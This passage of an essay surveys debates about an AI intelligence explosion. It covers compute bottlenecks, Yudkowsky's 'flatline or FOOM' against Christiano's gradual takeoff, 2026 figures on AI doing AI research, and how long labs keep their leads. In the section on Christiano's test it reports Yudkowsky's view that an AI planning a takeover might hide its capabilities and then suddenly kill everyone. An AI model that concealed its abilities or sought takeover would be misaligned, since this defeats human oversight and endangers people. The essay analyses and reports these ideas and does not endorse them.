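(For a *ρ* of 0, the formula becomes the square root of *L*·*K*.) Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses −0.2 as an illustration, which means that even unlimited numbers of superintelligent AIs could make software progress only about 30 times as fast. That would still fit a year of progress into twelve days, but with a *ρ* of −1 they couldn't even triple the speed. The first three rows are similar for a tenfold increase in labor, which is roughly the kind of change we might have data on, but they differ enormously for the increase that automation would bring.

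The limit is also relative to where the company starts. For a company with the same computers but only one researcher, the formula would give a limit of thirty times that person's progress, even though a thousand good researchers could probably do better. So we can't apply the formula without knowing whether today's companies are already short of computers or still short of people.

Ho and Whitfill tried to measure the effect of the bottleneck with figures from OpenAI for 2022 to 2025. OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its computing power 3.7-fold, while software efficiency in the industry roughly tripled. In 2024 the company spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on computing for research. After adjusting for other costs, Ho and Whitfill gave computing power a weight of about two-thirds and labor a weight of one-third. With a *ρ* of 0, the formula gives an *r* of about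 0.96 when both inputs grow. But an explosion driven only by software increases labor while the number of computers stays fixed, so only a third of the return remains.

The same correction lowers the estimates from published papers from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6. In the 17-month example, it lowers *λ* from 1.40 to 0.47 and the feedback exponent from 0.39 to −0.54. Nine doublings would then take about 23 years. This one assumption about computers therefore affects the result more than all the uncertainty about how quickly ideas get harder to find.

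### How large does an experiment have to be?

Better software might also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. Suppose a company has 1,000 units of computing power for experiments, and each experiment trains a small model that needs 10 units, so the company can run 100 experiments. If its software becomes twice as efficient, each model needs only 5 units, and the company can run 200. It also has twice as many automated researchers. Both inputs have doubled without any new computers, so there is no reason to divide *r* by three.

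But an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one. Suppose an experiment is reliable only if it uses at least a tenth as much computing power as the company's largest training run, which takes 100 units. If better software halves the computing power needed to train the same model, the company will still use 100 units, to train a better one. Each experiment will still take 10 units and the company can still run only 100 of them, so the bottleneck remains however efficient the software becomes.

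Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, got opposite answers in these two cases. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to examine how the companies responded when the price of computing changed relative to salaries. If that relative price halves and companies buy four times as much computing per researcher, computing and researchers are good substitutes. If companies buy only 1.4 times as much, they are complements.

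Whitfill and Wu found that computing power and labor were substitutes when they counted computing power in the ordinary way, but very strong complements when they assumed that experiments have to keep up with the largest training runs. The difference makes sense, because a company with a hundred times as much computing power can't run any more of these large experiments if its training runs have also grown a hundredfold. But the data cover only four companies over eleven years, which gives at most 44 yearly observations, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls the findings inconclusive.

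The example of the transformer suggests that experiments can be smaller than the largest training runs, but only up to a point. Small experiments like those of Gundlach and colleagues could have shown a company that the transformer was promising, but not how promising. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) reached a similar conclusion from his team's research at the University of Chicago, which found that the improvements that help large models most also take the most computing power to find and test.

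An AI might learn to make better predictions from small experiments, which would weaken the objection. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed, and say that an explosion driven by software alone looks impossible if experiments must grow with the largest training runs. I think this is the main uncertainty in the forecasts, because an explosion needs both a large supply of new ideas and a way to test them with little compute.

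### Epoch AI's proposed experiments

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have already learned most of what they can from the existing data. They propose giving randomly chosen groups of researchers different amounts of computing power and comparing how much each group improves the software. If a group with a tenth of the computing power made nearly as much progress, computing power would be a less serious bottleneck. Random assignment matters because the best researchers tend to work where there is already a lot of computing power, which makes it hard to tell from ordinary records whether the researchers or the computing power produced the progress.

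They would also test how often methods that work in small models also work in large ones, and how much progress comes from better training data. If most of the gains come from data, they would consider an intelligence explosion less likely. An AI might still be able to improve the data by filtering out mistakes or inventing new problems.

These experiments would be expensive, because learning whether a method works in the largest models requires training one, and few organizations can afford that. A commenter on the post doubted that the proposed tests would add much to existing machine learning research, and suggested studying what stops AI from doing particular research tasks, such as its need for large amounts of data or its difficulty in learning on the job. Such studies would help predict when AI can take over the research, but not how much progress the research would then produce.

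Companies could provide some of the missing information without running new experiments. Chan and colleagues want them to disclose how they divide their research spending among people, computers for experiments, and computers for running AI researchers. Ho and Whitfill based the two-thirds weight for computing power in their correction on a single company's budget, and better figures could change it.

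### How much of the 2013 program is complete?

In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky could only argue about whether diminishing returns would matter. Economists have since done much of the first of the three steps in Yudkowsky's program by turning the main positions into exact relationships between research and progress. Someone who expects a fizzle can now say that *β* is larger than *λ*, or that experiments have to grow with training runs, and someone who expects an explosion has to deny both.

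The second step is a common model, in which the growth equation covers diminishing returns and the formula for labor and computing power covers the bottleneck. But researchers still have to guess how *λ* and *β* might change as AIs become more capable. Both numbers are based on research done by people, so Yudkowsky's point about the Lucas critique applies to them too.

Forethought's simulation resembles the third step, in which researchers would assign probabilities to the possible curves, but its results depend heavily on the ranges Forethought chose, because historical evidence does little to narrow them. Yudkowsky had expected the facts to eliminate most of the curves that don't lead to an explosion, but measurements since then have not ruled out either sign of the feedback exponent.

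The equations also mostly treat better software as a larger number of equally capable researchers, which Yudkowsky would have found unsatisfying. Ord says they therefore describe a labor explosion rather than an intelligence explosion. This is close to Hanson's economy of copied workers, except that the workers also reduce the computing power each copy needs. Ho and Whitfill observe that an infinite number of copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would arguably achieve little. If Yudkowsky was right that better minds are worth more than extra ones, the returns could be higher than these estimates suggest. They could also be lower, because intelligence may have grown more slowly than efficiency. Nobody has found a scale for measuring intelligence.

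## Does the feedback start at a threshold or build up gradually?

In *Hard Takeoff*, a post from December 2008, Yudkowsky claimed that an AI that improves itself will either run out of improvements quickly or go foom. He thought he could predict this without measuring the returns to research. For the AI to grow at a pace that people would find normal, its returns would have to diminish at exactly the right rate, which he thought unlikely. He called this narrow possibility the "soft takeoff keyhole", and in the comments he shortened his prediction to "flatline or FOOM".

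An AI can flatline in this sense and still be improving. Yudkowsky counted an AI with a fifty-year backlog of changes as flatlined, even if it would eventually go foom. He claimed that a self-improving AI would be either much slower or much faster than people are used to. He compared this to temperature, since most of the universe is far too cold or hot for people, and places like Earth are exceptions.

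A reader named Phil asked how Yudkowsky could know this, when the same post said that no mathematics could predict an AI's course. Yudkowsky replied that people who don't know where an asteroid will go can still estimate how small a region it must pass through to hit Earth. For example, suppose an AI's doubling time could be anything from a second to a billion years, with every tenfold range equally likely. The chance that it falls between one and twenty years is then about 8 percent.

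But the people who build an AI work at human speed, so its doubling time isn't a random draw. Another reader pointed out that people would do all the work of improving the AI at first, possibly for many years. An AI that starts slowly can also stay in the keyhole for a long time. Suppose its first doubling takes ten years and each later one takes 76 percent as long as the one before, as in the 17-month example by Chan and colleagues. It then grows at a human pace for 38 years before its doubling time falls below a year.

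### Between a compiler and von Neumann

In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky tried to work out how capable an AI would have to be to start an intelligence explosion. Good had assumed a machine that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Yudkowsky thought this was much more than necessary, since an AI could be excellent at computer science and still bad at manipulating people.

To set an upper limit on the threshold, he imagined an AI with John von Neumann's mind that thinks faster and explores more ideas at once than any previous AI designer. He argued that if this AI couldn't build anything better than itself, people couldn't either. So if an explosion is possible at all, this AI should be able to start one.

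To set a lower limit on the threshold, he looked at programs that had already failed to start the feedback. An optimizing compiler stalls when run on itself. Genetic algorithms, which imitate mutation and selection, can design a radio antenna but nothing like a spider's brain. Natural selection built human brains without foresight, but by one rough estimate it took 10^30 to 10^40 organisms to do so. Human engineers are far cleverer than natural selection, but they had worked on AI for only about sixty years.

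Yudkowsky thought there was a wide range between these cases. An AI might be worse at design than a computer scientist but try many more designs, and it might need far fewer attempts than natural selection. It could also use every improvement in its next search, which natural selection could not do. His median guess was that an explosion needs much more than an improved compiler or genetic algorithm, but significantly less than the fast von Neumann. He admitted that he based this mostly on ignorance, since the answer is unlikely to lie close to either end of such a wide range.

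New AI systems keep combining more intelligence with more search than any before them, and none has gone foom. Yudkowsky used Laplace's rule of succession, which can estimate the chance of something that hasn't happened yet. After *n* failures, it gives the next attempt a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of success. After fifty failures this is about 2 percent, but the chance that at least one of the next fifty attempts succeeds is about 50 percent. So Yudkowsky could doubt that the next system would go foom and still expect a later one to. But the rule gives the same numbers for any event that has failed to happen fifty times, even an impossible one.

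He also allowed that an AI might not be able to usefully improve itself until it can do computer science about as well as people, just as a mouse would have a hard time redesigning mice. In that case, people would have to make nearly all the improvements until the AI reached their level.

### Christiano's mediocre self-improver

Paul Christiano's essay "Takeoff Speeds" (2018) argues that the feedback would build up gradually. He expects that before anyone builds an AI that is great at improving AI, someone will build one that is mediocre at it, and companies will use it to speed up research. Progress will already be very fast when the great one arrives, so the new system will continue an acceleration that people can already see. Christiano still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, as Scott Alexander points out in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

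The multiplication factor *k* is the number of further improvements the AI makes as a direct result of each improvement. If *k* is 0.5, each improvement that people make leads to half an improvement by the AI, then a quarter, and so on, for a total of two including the original. The AI would stall on its own, but with people supplying new improvements, progress is twice as fast as it would be without the AI. The general formula for this speedup is 1/(1 − *k*). Progress is ten times as fast when *k* is 0.9 and a hundred times as fast when *k* is 0.99, so the AI's contribution becomes very large before *k* reaches 1.

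Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that there is a very large gap in behavior between a *k* of 0.999 and one of 1.001. This table shows how many improvements follow from a single human one, counting the first:

| *k* | After 100 rounds | After 1,000 rounds | After 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 63 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 95 | 632 | 1,000 |
| 1.001 | 105 | 1,717 | 22 million |

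The two values of *k* produce very different results only after thousands of rounds. If a round lasts a week, the results still differ by less than a factor of three after nineteen years, whereas if it lasts a minute, they differ by a factor of about 22,000 after a week. So the threshold matters most for an AI that can try out changes to itself in minutes, as Yudkowsky imagined, and much less for one that has to wait weeks for each training run.

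Christiano's argument also depends on *k* rising slowly enough for people to notice. Suppose moving from 0.5 to 0.9 takes as much progress as people alone would make in five years, and moving from 0.9 to 0.99 takes the same amount again. The first move takes at most two and a half years, because progress is already twice as fast at 0.5. The second takes at most six months, so most of the warning comes early even though the build-up is gradual.

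Yudkowsky thought there would be much less warning than this. He complained that Christiano was tacitly assuming a gap of five years rather than five days when he said a mediocre self-improver would come "before" a great one. People took about 10,000 years to go from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to being barely able to build AI, which is almost no time on an evolutionary scale. Yudkowsky translated this into a gap of about a month for AI, or possibly an hour. But the estimate assumes that evolution's timescale corresponds to that of AI research, and there is no good reason to think it does.

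### Four years before one

People who disagree about the speed of AI progress often mean different things by "slow". According to AI Impacts, Nick Bostrom called a takeoff "slow" if it lasts decades or centuries and "fast" if it lasts minutes to days, but it is often unclear what would count as a takeoff. Christiano proposed a test that anyone could check: a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles.

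Doubling output in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year. World output currently grows about 3 percent a year, doubling about every 25 years. Christiano therefore expects the world economy to grow several times faster than it ever has, for years, before AI becomes powerful enough to double output in a single year.

The test measures AI's effects on the economy, which may lag behind AI itself. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* explains how an AI sector could grow at a constant rate and still fail the test. Suppose AI supplies 0.1 percent of world output and doubles every three months, while everything else grows by 3 percent a year. At these constant rates, AI overtakes the rest of the economy after two and a half years. World output has risen only about 12 percent when its first one-year doubling begins, so no four-year doubling has been completed by then. Someone who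 looked only at world output would see a sudden jump.

Yudkowsky expected output to fail the test for other reasons. He thought regulators would keep useful products off the market, and had said seriously that AI might destroy the world before ordinary people could buy a self-driving car. He also thought an AI planning to take over might pretend to be less capable than it was. He expected world output to grow by roughly 5 percent a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone, so it would never double in four years.

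Because of these objections, we couldn't tell from a failed test whether the AI itself had improved gradually. A four-year doubling would be better evidence, because it would show that weaker AI can transform the economy before a runaway, despite regulators and anything the AI might be hiding.

### The 2021 discussions

Yudkowsky and Christiano debated these arguments in a series of written exchanges in 2021. They spent much of the time looking for a prediction they disagreed on. Christiano was willing to predict smooth progress for almost anything measurable, such as spending on AI or AI's scores on tests. Yudkowsky did not dispute that some curves would be smooth, but he denied that anyone knew how those curves related to the abilities that matter.

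Alexander illustrates this with an AI whose IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. The year it goes from 5 to 15, researchers publish a paper in a minor journal, and the year it goes from 66 to 200, everything in society changes. The growth rate is the same in both years, but nobody could have predicted the change in society from the curve without knowing which level of ability would matter.

This is a good reply to someone who infers small effects from a smooth curve, but it also makes the threshold hard to test, because almost any history of steady progress is compatible with a jump just ahead. In Alexander's summary, Christiano and Yudkowsky both expect steady growth, but Yudkowsky expects it to end with everyone suddenly dying. They eventually found something to bet on, which was whether an AI would soon win the International Mathematical Olympiad. Yudkowsky thought this a little more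 likely than Christiano did, but Alexander couldn't see how the result would bear on their main dispute.

Alexander found a more specific disagreement about research. On Christiano's view, AI takes over research bit by bit, until people contribute only a tiny part of each discovery and their disappearance makes little difference. Yudkowsky could answer that no AI can do two-thirds of the work of groundbreaking research, because all of it requires the same general ability. Alexander thought this was wrong. He argued that interns in many laboratories do most of the work but still need a brilliant professor for some problems, so some levels of intelligence must be enough for part of the research.

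Alexander also doubted that the nuclear pile was a good comparison, because neutrons escape from a pile but an AI keeps the improvements it makes. He imagined Elon Musk replacing his brain with an equally capable computer, becoming immortal, and tinkering with his own mind. If Musk needed a year to gain one IQ point, nothing would stop him from gaining another. The only question would be whether the second point took more or less time than the first.

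The answer depends on the feedback exponent. An AI like Alexander's Musk has a threshold between slowing down and speeding up, but not between stopping and continuing. If the first point takes a year and each later point takes 2 percent longer than the one before, the hundredth takes about seven years. If each takes 2 percent less time instead, the hundredth takes about seven weeks. The first few points take about a year each in both cases, so a small difference near the threshold would be almost invisible at the start.

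### Chollet's linear progress

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, made a different case against a breakthrough in his 2017 essay "The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion". He argued that self-improving systems already exist and that they progress at a roughly linear rate. His closest example to a self-improving AI was science, which produces better tools for doing science. The number of researchers also doubles every couple of decades, and their computers keep getting faster. Yet he thought physics had advanced about as much from 1900 to 1950 as from 1950 to 2000. He argued that each discovery leaves harder ones to make, and that as a field grows, researchers have more to learn and find it harder to keep up with one another.

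Yudkowsky published a reply the next month. In his 2013 report, he had already objected to this kind of evidence because science improves people's tools but not their brains.

This is a fair objection, but it doesn't explain why better minds would overcome the difficulties that Chollet described. His evidence is also more pessimistic than "linear" suggests, because science progressed linearly only while its inputs grew exponentially. If a self-improving AI faced the same returns and nobody supplied more researchers or computers, its progress would slow unless each step made it better at research by a constant percentage. Chollet had no measurement of that percentage for AI.

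### What AI does for AI research in 2026

The most direct figures come from Anthropic, which reported in September 2026 that its AI system Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervised the work that Claude led. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so it would be useful for someone outside the company to repeat them.

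If Claude did 26 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed, half the work would have to take no time. So it isn't surprising that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the report it published with that model, finds no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI.

The writer Ramez Naam argued in the same month that the level of AI had risen but its rate of progress had not. An AI that is better than last year's at every task is evidence of progress, but an intelligence explosion requires progress to speed up. If AI's ability goes from 100 to 110 to 120 over two years, its level has risen by a fifth, but its rate of progress has stayed at 10 points a year.

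Naam's distinction is important because most of the striking figures describe how much AI is doing. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham and eight co-authors collect several of them:

- Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
- When Anthropic compared AI's decisions about research with those of human researchers, Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 percent of the time in April 2026. Models from 2025 did better 50 percent of the time.
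- OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing that it spent on running AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.
- Technical workers told METR, an organization that measures what AI can do, that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Researchers at Anthropic estimated a fourfold gain.

None of these figures measures how quickly AI improves. Longer programs aren't necessarily better, and OpenAI's figure is about spending. Workers can also misjudge their own productivity, and a 2025 study of experienced programmers found that AI tools had slowed them down. But the figures do show that companies now have something like Christiano's mediocre self-improver and are using it heavily.

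### Fifteen percent per point

Cunningham and his co-authors tried to calculate how useful AI would have to be for its progress to keep accelerating without more people or computers, which they call a self-sustaining acceleration. They measured AI's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one scale.

Their condition multiplies three numbers, which have to come to more than 1:

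(return to research) × (research effort gained from better AI) × (ability gained from better algorithms)

They set the return to research, the ratio *r* in the economists' growth equation, at 1 because algorithms had become about three times as efficient each year while research effort had also roughly tripled. To estimate the effect of algorithms on ability, they used Epoch's finding that an AI gains about 4.5 points each time the effective amount of training computation doubles. They assumed that better algorithms help as much as more computers.

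With these values, doubling efficiency makes AI 4.5 points better, and that improvement must double research effort to keep the pace from falling. Cunningham and colleagues express this as a threshold of about 15 percent more research effort per point, compounded continuously, which is almost 17 percent for a single one-point step. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research that much more productive.

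The researchers had almost no direct evidence of how much each point raises engineers' productivity, so they made a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. If AI now makes them four times as productive, each point has raised productivity by about 9 percent. The researchers concluded that the loops are not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, but are getting stronger. For example, going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

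To reach the threshold, a 16-point rise would have to make research about twelve times as productive. Even the fourfold gain is well short of this, and the authors think it is very likely an overestimate. If the true gain was a factor of 1.4 to 2, each point added only 2 to 4 percent. An engineer's gain also overstates the gain in research effort, because experiments need computers as well as people.

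But the conclusion depends on the first number in the condition, the return to research. The same paper lists a 2026 estimate that the whole process of building an AI, including what developers do after the main training, becomes ten times as efficient each year instead of three. If research effort still triples, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 percent per point, below the estimate of 9 percent. Research effort may have grown faster than that recently, which would raise the threshold again. The conclusion is reasonable, but better data on quantities that the companies already know could change it.

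A loop too weak to sustain itself can still speed up progress a great deal. With these equations and a return of 1, a value of 9 percent per point would eventually make algorithms improve about 2.3 times as fast as people and additional computers could manage without the loop. At 4 percent, they would improve about 1.4 times as fast. Anthropic didn't find a sustained twofold acceleration, which suggests that the loop is weaker than the fourfold gain implies or hasn't had time to take full effect. In either case, the equations describe a gradual build-up like Christiano's, in which the speed-up grows as the loop strengthens toward the threshold.

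### Growth spurts

An AI could also cross the threshold for a while and then fall back below it. Cunningham and his co-authors consider an AI that can improve only some of the algorithms it depends on. Suppose training has two steps that each take half the computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that step ten times as efficient reduces the total computation from 100 to 55, so the whole process becomes only 1.8 times as efficient. Even unlimited improvement to that step could at most double the overall efficiency.

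This could look like the start of an explosion, since the algorithms that AI works on would improve faster and faster until the rest became the bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues think such growth spurts are very likely. AI gets the most practice at tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as making a program run faster. It is harder to check whether a new network design is better.

AI could likewise improve faster and faster at refining its own algorithms and at other tasks whose answers are easy to check, including much of mathematics, without becoming equally useful in the rest of the economy. World output could then grow slowly even as AI progress accelerated, and Christiano's test would not detect the acceleration. But AI with these narrow skills might eventually produce an algorithm that learns new subjects much more efficiently, which would spread the gains to the rest of the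 economy.

In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky allowed for bottlenecks and sudden windfalls, but he expected feedback to amplify them until the AI left the human timescale by either stalling or breaking through. If people find and remove each bottleneck in turn, however, a series of growth spurts could instead add up to years of fairly steady progress.

### With people and without them

The 2026 evidence comes from AI working with people, who choose the research problems, judge the results and step in when it gets stuck. Yudkowsky's claim was about a mind that improves itself without this help. A partly automated laboratory can progress steadily even if its AI would stall without people, so the steady progress so far is not evidence that the "keyhole", the range of returns at which self-improvement would proceed steadily, is wide.

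There is a little evidence about AI that works alone. Cunningham and his co-authors report a widely shared observation that when AI optimizes algorithms by itself, the improvements may quickly run into diminishing returns. This resembles what happened to Eurisko, and Yudkowsky would predict it for a system below the threshold. But Hanson, Christiano and Chollet could accept it too, so we can't infer from it whether a more capable system would keep improving.

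Yudkowsky does worse on how long the intermediate stage lasts. Alexander counted Codex, a 2021 OpenAI program that helped people write code, as an early contributor to AI research. If Codex was mediocre self-improvement, the stage has already lasted five years instead of a month. Yudkowsky could answer that Codex was only a tool, and that his month begins when an AI can improve itself without people. But then he would have to accept that AI can do a substantial part of the research before it can do all of it, as Christiano expected.

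If Christiano is right, the measured speed-up of AI research should rise from twofold to fourfold to tenfold, slowly enough for people to notice each stage, while they do less and less of the research themselves. World output should grow by something like 20 percent a year before it ever doubles in a single year. If one company's research speed-up went from twofold to a hundredfold within a few weeks, that would be strong evidence against him, particularly if the rest of the economy had changed little.

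If Yudkowsky is right, the speed-up should stay modest while people are still needed, and the important change should come once they aren't. The best test would be to give an AI a fixed set of computers, no further human help, and a broad task such as building a better version of itself. He should expect its improvements either to stop or to come much faster than people could make them. If successive AIs instead kept improving on their own for years at about the pace of a human laboratory, they would be in the narrow range between those outcomes, which he thought very unlikely.

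## Do the gains stay with the project that makes them?

Suppose two companies each have an AI that doubles in ability every three months, and one company is six months ahead. Its AI will stay four times as capable as its rival's for as long as both keep doubling. If the rival learns to copy every improvement within a month, the lead shrinks to one month and the leader's AI is only 26 percent more capable, even though the returns to research haven't changed.

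| Both AIs double every | Leader's advantage when six months ahead | Leader's advantage when one month ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 1.4 times | 1.06 times |
| Three months | 4 times | 1.3 times |
| Month | 64 times | 2 times |
| Week | 67 million times | 20 times |

Large returns don't guarantee that one project will get far ahead, because its rivals may copy an improvement, buy it, or discover it themselves. How much this helps them depends on how long it takes compared with the doubling time.

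In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky raised the same problem with countries, asking why the one that knows the most doesn't keep pulling further ahead if knowledge makes it easier to gain more knowledge. His answer was that knowledge crosses borders. China's economy was growing about 8 percent a year and Australia's about 3 percent because China could easily import what others had already learned. Our ancestors did keep pulling further ahead of chimpanzees, because a useful mutation in one species couldn't spread to the other.

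### Lawnmowers and leaks

Hanson had approached the question through ordinary business competition. In "Friendliness Factors", a post from November 2008 in the ebook by Hanson and Yudkowsky, he imagined several firms developing the next lawnmower or cell phone and asked what would make the best product much better than the others. He listed fifteen factors, including these:

| Factor | Effect on the gap | Reason |
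|---|---|---|
| Cumulative advantage | Wider | Winning once helps a firm win again |
| Grabbing first | Wider | A firm can seize and defend a resource for much less than it is worth |
| Lumpy design | Wider | Quality depends on a few crucial choices |
| Interdependence | Narrower | Firms supply one another, so the winner's gains also help its suppliers |
| Leaks | Narrower | Competitors copy the best product |
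| Shared standards | Narrower | Competitors can understand and use what leaks |
| Antitrust | Narrower | Society stops a few firms from winning too much |

When more firms compete, the winner tends to beat the runner-up by less but the average firm by more.

Hanson found the historical trend encouraging. Our form of life seems to have wiped out every trace of any other on Earth, but farming and industry produced much smaller gaps between winners and losers. He attributed the smaller gaps mainly to information leaking more easily.

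Yudkowsky agreed with the list and added several factors. The most important was "recursivity", or how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work. He thought this and cumulative advantage explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. He also pointed out that many people can use the same design at once, while an AI that takes over poorly defended computers can keep other AIs out. Hanson added many of these suggestions to his list but didn't see why AIs should have more cumulative advantage than human teams with good tools.

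Some factors on the list favor one side and some favor the other, and neither man gave them weights, so we can't use the list to decide which side is right. But it does give us things to check, such as whether AI projects use similar designs and how quickly their discoveries leak.

### Apples and toasters

Yudkowsky thought AI projects would have little to trade. In "Permitted Possibilities and Locality", he described what he took to be Hanson's scenario, in which many specialized AIs exchange knowledge and skills and grow together. He doubted that such specialists could exist, because human abilities draw on many parts of the mind at once. He compared an AI that could do biology research about as well as people, but couldn't learn other jobs, to a world economy that can make toasters but not light bulbs.

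Yudkowsky then considered AIs that try to trade what they have learned. In 2008, a chess programmer could get a database of past games, but nobody sold what one program had learned in a form that another could use. Even two AIs with identical code would have trouble. If both see an apple for the first time, each forms its own concept of it and builds further ideas on that concept. They could point to the apple to match up the two concepts, but they would need a special language to exchange everything else. AIs with different designs would find this much harder. He therefore expected each project to collect the raw data and let its own AI do the learning, especially as computing got cheaper.

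He similarly argued that an AI can change its own code much more easily than it can sell the change to an AI with a different design. He accepted that some general algorithms would be easier to trade. But AIs that could understand and install them would already be able to do AI theory, and he expected the foom to have started by then.

The last step assumes that the AIs do the trading themselves. A human engineer can read about an algorithm and install it in an AI that doesn't understand it, so improvements can spread long before any AI can do AI theory.

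Yudkowsky also argued that people would not necessarily benefit if AIs shared their gains widely. Nobody can install a better algorithm in a human brain, so humanity would be like a country that can't adopt the new technology. In Hanson's scenario, many projects share the gains, but biological humans could still fall behind all of them.

### One design wins

Hanson replied three days later with "Shared AI Wins". He wrote that almost every new technology first appears in many styles and then settles into one that later seems obvious. For example, some cars once ran on steam, and some mail was carried through tubes by air pressure. As people learn what works, they also benefit from using the same thing as everyone else, and those who stick with an unusual standard tend to lose out. He therefore saw the variety of designs at AI conferences as normal for a young field full of visionaries. He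 thought commercial developers would try much harder to be compatible, and that a loner starting from scratch would rarely beat a group that shared its improvements.

Hanson was right about the convergence. Most leading AI systems now use the transformer, and *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* points out that improving it could help with speech, text and images. The review sides with Hanson on trade in both learned knowledge and algorithms.

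Learned knowledge has also turned out to be easier to reuse than Yudkowsky expected. Developers routinely take a network that someone else trained on text or photographs and adapt it to a new task, or extend a language model to handle images. They can also combine two networks by averaging their parameters. If a parameter is 0.2 in one image generator and 0.4 in another, it becomes 0.3 in the merged version, which can combine what both had learned.

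Averaging works when the two networks come from the same original and have changed only a little since. Two networks trained separately from scratch usually store what they learn in different places, so averaging them would produce nonsense. Averaging related networks resembles the exception Yudkowsky allowed for AIs built on the same design by the same programmers, though he expected sharing between even those AIs to take a fair amount of work. His more general mistake was treating the variety of designs in 2008 as a lasting obstacle.

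Yudkowsky had partly changed his mind by 2013. Chess programs had improved faster once their developers published the code, and this, together with Hanson's argument, moved him "significantly" toward taking seriously a scenario in which projects share their gains. But he still expected one project to pull ahead, mainly because he thought the returns on cognitive reinvestment would be large enough to outweigh the other factors.

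### Seven weeks at the top

If gains stayed with the projects that made them, we might expect one AI company to be well ahead by now. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped Epoch AI's Capabilities Index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The longest lead since then, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive seven* reports that the lead changed 17 times from February 2024 to June 2026, and that the median leading model stayed on top for about seven weeks.

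These figures are for models, so they exaggerate how often one company overtook another. In April 2026, for example, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro replaced the company's own GPT-5.4 Pro. By Epoch's scores, OpenAI had the best publicly available model for the ten months after August 2025, except for about three weeks when Google's Gemini 3 Pro was ahead. But its lead was sometimes tiny. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0 less than seven weeks later, each with a margin of error of several points.

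Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, show how far behind a project would be if it relied on what is freely available. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best of them have trailed the best closed models by four months on average, or 8 points on the index. Its earlier estimate was three months and 7 points. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an open model took more than a year to match GPT-4, while DeepSeek-R1 appeared only four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model, though it didn't fully catch up. Epoch AI also found a somewhat longer gap between countries, with Chinese models trailing American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and never by less than four.

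The lag also depends on the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for hacking and computer security, and about seven months for working out how to assemble IKEA furniture. Using a different index, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that the open model GLM-5.2 had matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. On Epoch's index, the same model scored slightly below Gemini 3 Pro, which was seven months old. These figures give the age of the closed models that open models have already caught up with. Open models could take longer to match today's best closed models.

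A lag of four to seven months is short compared with some versions of foom. In a two-year foom, which Yudkowsky considered fast enough, rivals who could reproduce each improvement within seven months would have most of that time to catch up. If the foom took a week, they would still be working on improvements from before it started. In the 2013 report he gave an extreme example, a trick that produces superintelligence and molecular nanotechnology within five seconds of its discovery. A second project would be very unlikely to find the trick in the same five seconds.

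### What could make a lead last

Hanson still thinks that growth will be shared. In a more recent debate, he said that the spread of innovations has typically mattered more than their invention, and that it is hard for a small part of the world to grow much faster than the rest for long, since it grows mostly by trading with everyone else. The record of AI since 2023 fits his view well.

However, a company with a million copies of an AI could spread a discovery among all of them almost at once, without telling anyone outside. If the slow spread of discoveries usually holds growth back, the company would have removed that obstacle for itself but not for anyone else. It would still need to buy chips and electricity from other companies, but it could do so without sharing its discoveries.

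Whether a company would keep a discovery secret depends on whether secrecy or sharing is more profitable. Yudkowsky's example of sharing was the novelist Stephen King, who earns far more by selling a book to hundreds of thousands of readers than he could gain by keeping it to himself. Hedge funds, by contrast, keep their trading methods secret because the methods lose their value once everyone uses them. AI companies now do some of both, selling access to their models but not publishing everything about how they build them.

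As AI gets better at research, secrecy could become more profitable. Suppose a company makes a discovery worth a billion dollars to a rival, but can use it to make further discoveries within days. Yudkowsky argued that if the later discoveries were powerful enough, the company would gain more by keeping quiet and using them first than by selling the original one.

A company could also keep its best model for internal use. Selling access to a model shows rivals what is possible and lets them train their own models on its answers. An internal model would give them neither advantage, and it might not appear in public rankings. For example, Epoch AI lists an unreleased mathematics system from Google DeepMind without giving it a score. The seven-week figure is therefore good evidence about models customers can use, but it can't rule out a longer lead inside a company.

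Automating research could stop other leaks. Human researchers publish papers, talk to friends and change employers, while an AI researcher can stay on its owner's computers. But automation could also help rivals rediscover each other's results. Two companies that give similar AIs the same problem will probably find many of the same solutions, and each can run large numbers of AIs to look for them. We don't yet know which effect would be larger.

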